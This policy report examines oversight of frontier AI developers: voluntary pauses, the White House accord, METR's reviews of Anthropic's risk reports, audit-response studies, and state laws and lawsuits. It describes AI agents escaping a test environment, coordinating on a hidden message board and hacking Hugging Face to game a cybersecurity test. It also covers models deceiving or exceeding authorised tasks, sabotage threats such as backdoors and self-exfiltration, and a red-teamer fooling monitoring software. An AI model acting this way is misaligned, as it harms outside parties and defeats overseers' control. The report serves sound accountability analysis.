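Companies have also held back products at a cost to themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

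OpenAI gave up a release in a highly competitive market, though no regulator ordered it to. The framework may not have been the reason. Version 2 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so a finding about deception might not have triggered any of its thresholds. Public pressure may also have contributed, since OpenAI made the decision two months after its models had hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, and the day before a White House meeting on AI safety.

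Anthropic followed in November. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause does not apply to development. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that companies which adopt responsible practices put pressure on their rivals to copy them.

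These decisions show that insiders sometimes choose caution over revenue, but not how often those who urge caution are overruled. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu (2026) summarises the report in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies announce the releases they cancel, but outsiders learn of an ignored warning only if somebody leaks it.

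### The White House accord

That same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own frameworks, did not sign.

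Each company agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
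4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

On paper, this fills several of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues had found in governance. It also assigns responsibility for fixing problems, which audit schemes often neglect. But all the findings stay inside the company. None of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public, or a way for outsiders to challenge a conclusion. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to.

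There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that nobody had announced any means of enforcement (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump expected the companies to restrain each other because a disaster could destroy them. He said "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

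The nuclear industry also polices itself, but INPO inspects every plant and is backed by a regulator. The AI companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, but they did not agree to inspect one another. They are also direct competitors, whereas most utilities at the time served separate territories. The accord more closely resembles Responsible Care after that program added auditors.

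David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, put evaluators inside the companies and limit the speed of development. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. California already fines companies that break their own frameworks, but the accord adds no federal equivalent.

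In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group had adopted a charter by the middle of the month, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. It met the companies on 3 December and agreed the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

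| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to "aim" to meet the date for the board meeting, according to the White House's wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

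### Who counts as an auditor

The accord requires an "independent" auditor without defining the word. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not settle who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another the firm that designed its controls, and both could claim to have complied. The criticism is valid, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules about qualifications.

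Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent checks of each audit's quality. These checks could work like Gujarat's backchecks if a second team repeated some of the tests. Qualifications alone would achieve less, since Gujarat's auditors and the certifier of PIP's implants were qualified. Even with all of these remedies, the developer could still choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did.

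Anthropic has stricter rules for the reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, the people doing the review must not have close personal ties to its staff, and the reviewing organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. The other signatories could adopt these rules without waiting for a law.

An auditor also needs access to the models and the evidence, enough time, and freedom to report bad news. The accord specifies none of these, so each company will negotiate them with the auditor it wants to hire. Under the December timetable, a company can sign the audit contract a month before it must settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess.

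## Outside reviews of AI companies' risk claims

Some AI companies let outsiders read unpublished safety evidence well before the accord, negotiating the terms of each review separately. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments between October 2025 and November 2026. METR's staff gained far more access to the company over that period, but by the end they could share much less of what they learned.

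METR does not charge for the reviews. It is funded mainly by donations, turns down gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, and has not accepted funding from the companies. The companies do give it large amounts of free tokens for using their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

### A rehearsal with Claude Opus 4

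The first review covered a report that Anthropic wrote as practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe, such as hiding a backdoor in code, poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's systems. The argument relied on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

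METR received the unredacted report, an internal critique of it by another Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its verdict would depend on, but it could not publish the answers.

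METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. It mainly disputed Anthropic's claim that a deceptive model would give itself away in its chain of thought, the written notes that models like Opus 4 use to work through a problem and that the developer can read. METR replied that a model might not need to write down a simple bad motive, so it could act on it "instinctually" and the monitors would find nothing. METR did not think this was likely in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

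Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than half of the original ones. The counts don't show how many it dealt with by finding better evidence and how many by making a more careful claim.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR judged them small, clearly marked and justified. The only redactions that affected its conclusions removed details of how much Opus 4 differed in training and abilities from the models just before and after it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had withheld, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing and that someone outside the company had seen it.

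### Right answer, poor evidence

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. It published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions and explained the differences. METR found most of the evidence clear but questioned how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect misbehaviour. It also used its own measurements, including an estimate of how long a software task the model could complete, so it did not rely entirely on information from the company.

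The next review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it fully.

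METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and because there had been no reports of Opus 4.6 automating a major field since its release. An official who only wanted to know whether the model was safe could accept this result, but Anthropic will have to make the same argument about stronger models, for which reassuring outside evidence may not exist.

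Anthropic shared further non-public material for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The second version of the review accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, and METR committed to publishing a third if the actual corrections differed significantly.

### Four companies at once

The same month, METR published a comparison across companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study whether AI agents working inside the companies could start operating without permission. METR considered what the agents could do, why they might do it and whether anyone would stop them. It tested internal models and could read their chains of thought.

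Each company received a private report and then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one, but METR gave the companies no editorial control over the rest. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. Reviewing four companies together prevents any one of them from choosing the question that suits it best. Taking part was voluntary, though, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

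A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But METR (2026) said the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can with a model. METR concluded that such an attack would be very hard for current models.

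That is a reasonable inference because planning an attack on a monitoring system takes a lot of thought, and today's models do most of their hard thinking in writing. The inference would fail for a model that could plan the attack without writing out its reasoning. METR had raised a milder form of that worry about Opus 4 the year before.

### Desks inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them. The company compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners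 answer to a regulator that can punish the bank. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

The earlier terms had been much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the announcement, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the company's August risk report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic redacted nothing but suggested small changes, which METR made without altering any conclusion.

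Anthropic deserves credit for not using the veto. But if a company blocks a review, the public may never learn that the review existed, so the published record will consist mostly of reviews that companies chose not to block.

### The factor of two

Anthropic's August risk report also covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". One of the company's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of progress.

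*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

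The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold, which was what readers most needed to know. Outsiders could have discovered this omission only through a reviewer who had read both versions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so.

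METR was meanwhile conducting its own investigation of the question, and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic paid nothing but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

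Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, but called this estimate subjective and very uncertain.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests of a model's abilities. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. These figures do not establish whether the pace of progress has doubled, so METR relied heavily on evidence it could not publish to reach its verdict.

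Even so, the public learned something it could not have worked out alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that, from the released models alone, one could argue that a single model had made a jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument untenable.

In a companion review of the August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent, because an early warning should come before the danger. But this warning became public almost four months after 15 July. If the rate of progress really had doubled, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' progress at the old rate in that time.

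### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe the risks in its filings for investors. In the first week of November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall progress and future models rather than on what it had observed from current models.

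How much METR influenced this change is unclear. Anthropic first warned investors before METR published, but the company must already have seen METR's text to redact it. Lawyers preparing a share sale also have their own reasons to disclose a risk early.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had probably already passed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works for METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her post is a good example of how outsiders can check whether the published figures are consistent with each other.

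To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and doubled progress would be 81-fold. With computing power still only tripling, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one. Cotra estimates that algorithms are advancing two to three times as fast as before.

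Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms requires researchers to work about four to nine times faster, the square of that speed-up. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find.

Anthropic's staff had said in informal emoji-reaction polls that AI made them about 12 times faster. Cotra's estimate is close to that figure, but the match is weak confirmation because her inputs could have produced a much lower number and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Brinsa reports that METR also treated the polls as very loose evidence. Readers can follow every step of Cotra's calculation, but they must trust METR about the doubling it starts from.

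### Secrets that might speed up rivals

METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

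Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, publishing those details would add to the danger METR was trying to measure, and Anthropic could not take them back once competitors had read them.

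This is a better reason for hiding a method than for hiding a growth rate or a forecast, from which rivals can learn how fast Anthropic is moving but not how it does so. But even a bare number can help a competitor if it shows which line of research is working. Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument support exactly the same redactions, which is a problem because Anthropic alone decided what to remove. In 2025 METR called the company's redactions reasonable. This time it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and, according to Brinsa, wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

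METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This protection is valuable because it prevents a company from hiding the fact that it removed evidence. But it does not help much when a company cancels part of the work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so it could tell the public only that the check had not gone ahead.

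METR's conclusions could be checked without publishing all the evidence. Someone else could read it in confidence, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read INPO's reports at the plants. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions in order to get the assessment at all, but he wanted Congress to subpoena the full version. A second evaluator could also repeat part of METR's analysis under the same secrecy, much as Gujarat's backcheckers repeated the auditors' readings. Either check would reduce the public's dependence on a single team's judgment without revealing anything to competitors.

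### What companies do with the findings

A review reduces risk only if the company acts on it. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center tried to count how often companies do. Their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

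The researchers classified 211 of those findings as adverse findings about an identifiable model or company that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for company responses to 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86 per cent), they found no response that was specific, proportionate and publicly documented.

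A response counted if the company had taken a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. This strict definition excludes promises to look into the matter and repairs that the company never announced.

Some of the 154 findings may have innocent explanations. The company may have found the problem first and fixed it without mentioning the evaluator. It may have retired the model, or kept quiet about a new safeguard to avoid helping people get round it. The study also includes findings from as late as August 2026, and some companies may still have been working on those. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 57 per cent of the significant findings rather than 14 per cent. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities,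 so the Belfer Center limits its conclusion to what the public evidence shows.

But an evaluator cannot test a repair that hasn't been announced, and even an announced one may go unchecked. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

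Governments did not make up for the companies' silence. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings and took binding action in only one case. The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting problems and checking the corrections, like those that regulators of food, drugs, transport and finance already use.

### Four levels of assurance

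People use the word "audit" for anything from a few days with a public chatbot to METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much an audit is worth:

- AAL-1 describes the best practice that existed when they wrote, in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. They recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI generally.
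- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company as a whole. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with the auditor taking fewer assumptions for granted. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

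The fourth level shows how much present reviews depend on trust. An AI company that set out to deceive its auditors, as PIP deceived the certifier of its breast implants, might well succeed. METR's November work seems to fall between the first two levels. METR had unusually deep access, but only to answer one question, and the company could refuse requests. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should be able to see, among other things, how a company allocates its computing power, which is the check that Anthropic dropped.

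They also want audit conclusions to expire. An auditor would state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions were no longer met. For example, a finding about a company's models as of 15 July would no longer count once the company was using stronger ones. They propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

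The levels would make it harder for a company to present a light review as a thorough one. They do not cover what should happen when a company does badly in an audit, the area where the Belfer Center's researchers found the largest gap. Some of the proposal's many co-authors also belong to organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the work well and would benefit if audits became compulsory.

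### Independence, capacity and ideology

METR has avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing the AI companies' money, but the companies can still decide whether to let it in again. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when the plants stopped both choosing and paying them. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Losing access would hurt an evaluator that wants to study unreleased models about as much as losing a client would hurt an accountant.

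People also move between AI companies and the organizations that review them. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team was discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require a waiting period before anyone moves in either direction. That would remove the temptation to favor a prospective employer, but it would also shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

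The shortage may be less severe than it looks. The November assessment took about 28 weeks of one person's time. If each of the six companies in the White House accord needed four assessments of that size a year, the work would take roughly 660 weeks, or around 14 people working full time, which a charity with METR's income could afford. It would be harder to find 14 people who understand how frontier models are trained and whom the companies would trust with their secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

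Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, told a technology conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. She also warned that testing a model alone can mislead. Companies add software to a model to turn it into an agent, and a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. EconoTimes reports that she considers testing the complete agent still expensive.

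The dispute over ideology is harder to settle with rules. METR describes its mission as helping the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and says that humanity could lose control of systems more capable than itself. Some of its donors give money because they share this concern. A sceptic could fairly expect people with these views to see danger in ambiguous evidence. METR also helped invent the frameworks under which Anthropic writes its risk reports, so it has a stake in their success. One could equally worry that evaluators who share the outlook of a company's safety staff will believe them too readily.

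METR's record gives little support to the charge of alarmism. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low in October 2025, in May 2026 even though it found the evidence inadequate, and again in November. However, an overly trusting reviewer would also have agreed. On the speed of AI research, at least, METR's findings differed from its expectations. Mowshowitz observes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who now works there, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

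## Laws, complaints and lawsuits that test AI companies' safety claims

METR could study AI companies only on terms the companies had agreed to. An attorney general can demand documents without a company's consent, and a company that is sued has to answer in court. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, also turns voluntary safety frameworks into claims the state can test. Developers still decide most of what they promise, but the law bars them from acting contrary to what they publish.

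### What companies must publish, and what only officials see

SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), this is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do so by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

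The law does not set how much of this risk is acceptable. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessment and describes any role outside evaluators played. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must say what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

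Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services, but not the public, summaries of the risks from models they use internally and reports of critical safety incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, but the law firm ZwillGen explains that it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The attorney general will summarise employees' reports in the same way. The public may therefore learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

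Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation. Employees who work on catastrophic risks can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Anybody can report a critical incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office doesn't have to reply.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private citizens cannot sue under the act. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that the Illinois law, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The law also sets rules on what auditors can see,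 how long companies keep the audits and what they publish, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

In 2026 California passed two laws to prepare for a market in AI audits, though it does not require them. One calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors. The other sets up a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, compares the auditors to the accountants who check large companies' books, and points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. Developers will still be able to pick the most lenient firm on the register, as plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

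Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies disclose more to officials than to the public. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Developers of the most capable models send their frameworks and a detailed report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only when needed to deal with the risk. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a developer with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million.

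These laws do much more to help outsiders audit AI companies than to help them challenge those companies. Californians can read a company's framework and write to the attorney general if they think the company has broken it, but the attorney general does not have to act. The AI Act gives businesses that build products on another company's model a formal right to complain, and a panel of scientists can alert the AI Office to a danger. Ordinary users have no comparable right against the model's developer, whereas people who live near a nuclear reactor can at least ask for a hearing.

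### What "High" risk required of GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent attempt to use SB 53 against a company. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project argued OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

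OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI said the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

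The two readings differ only for a model that is good at hacking but cannot work alone for long, which is how OpenAI classified this one. So even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence depends on its own measurement of the model's autonomy.

The timing is awkward for OpenAI because it explained the ambiguous passage in the same document in which it announced the product. If the explanation changed the rule, SB 53 allows the change as long as OpenAI publishes and justifies it. If the explanation only clarified the rule, someone has to decide what the old text meant. No official finding on the complaint has become public, and the Midas Project has no right to demand one.

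A heavy penalty could also have discouraged companies from applying cautious labels in the future. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but it applied the label as a precaution.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. AI agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. OpenAI later reported compromised credentials on four other platforms.

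OpenAI did not itself discover the attack. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its findings alongside reports by two outside research organisations, including METR (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

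Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The difference affects the remedy. A company can lock the answers away, but this will not help much if agents will break into other people's computers for any information that might raise their score.

OpenAI let the investigators state that it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. METR had less freedom at Anthropic in November. But the OpenAI inquiry was short, took place on the company's terms, and concerned the conduct of the agents rather than the managers. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, did not need Boeing's permission to investigate the missing door-plug bolts. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes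 of incidents like OpenAI's.

The New York Times reported in September that executives dismissed warnings from staff, but this is still disputed. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), citing press reports of earlier red flags. They complained that OpenAI had not confirmed that its isolated environment was isolated. METR's investigation could not establish what managers knew, because records of how agents behaved do not show what an executive read or ignored. Emails and sworn testimony might, and a court can compel a company to produce both.

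The incident also revived the argument over OpenAI's framework, whose "Critical" level requires safeguards even during development. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the models looked "awfully like" they had met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project's founder agreed. One criterion is that a model can carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. People can disagree about whether Hugging Face was well defended and how general the goal was. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI decides first whether a model meets the criteria, and outsiders have no procedure for appealing.

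### California sues

Several states opened investigations. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on 30 September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment with most of their usual protections removed. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. That phrase covers two different accusations, that OpenAI had poor monitoring or that it knew about the danger and carried on. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

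The complaint's title page cites two older laws and does not mention SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under it, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even without proof that anyone meant it to. Bonta argues that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight and did not provide them. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its framework called for. This is the clearest example so far of a voluntary framework being used as evidence in court.

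The other law concerns public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable under it because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous. That case concerned paint already on people's walls, whereas Bonta is mostly worried about what OpenAI's next experiment might do.

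A prosecutor might prefer these laws to SB 53 because SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic scale. The break-in is not known to have hurt anyone, so OpenAI may not have had to report it on that ground. SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's code is broader and calls for signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is injured. It is less clear how the code would apply to an experimental model that nobody in Europe can use.

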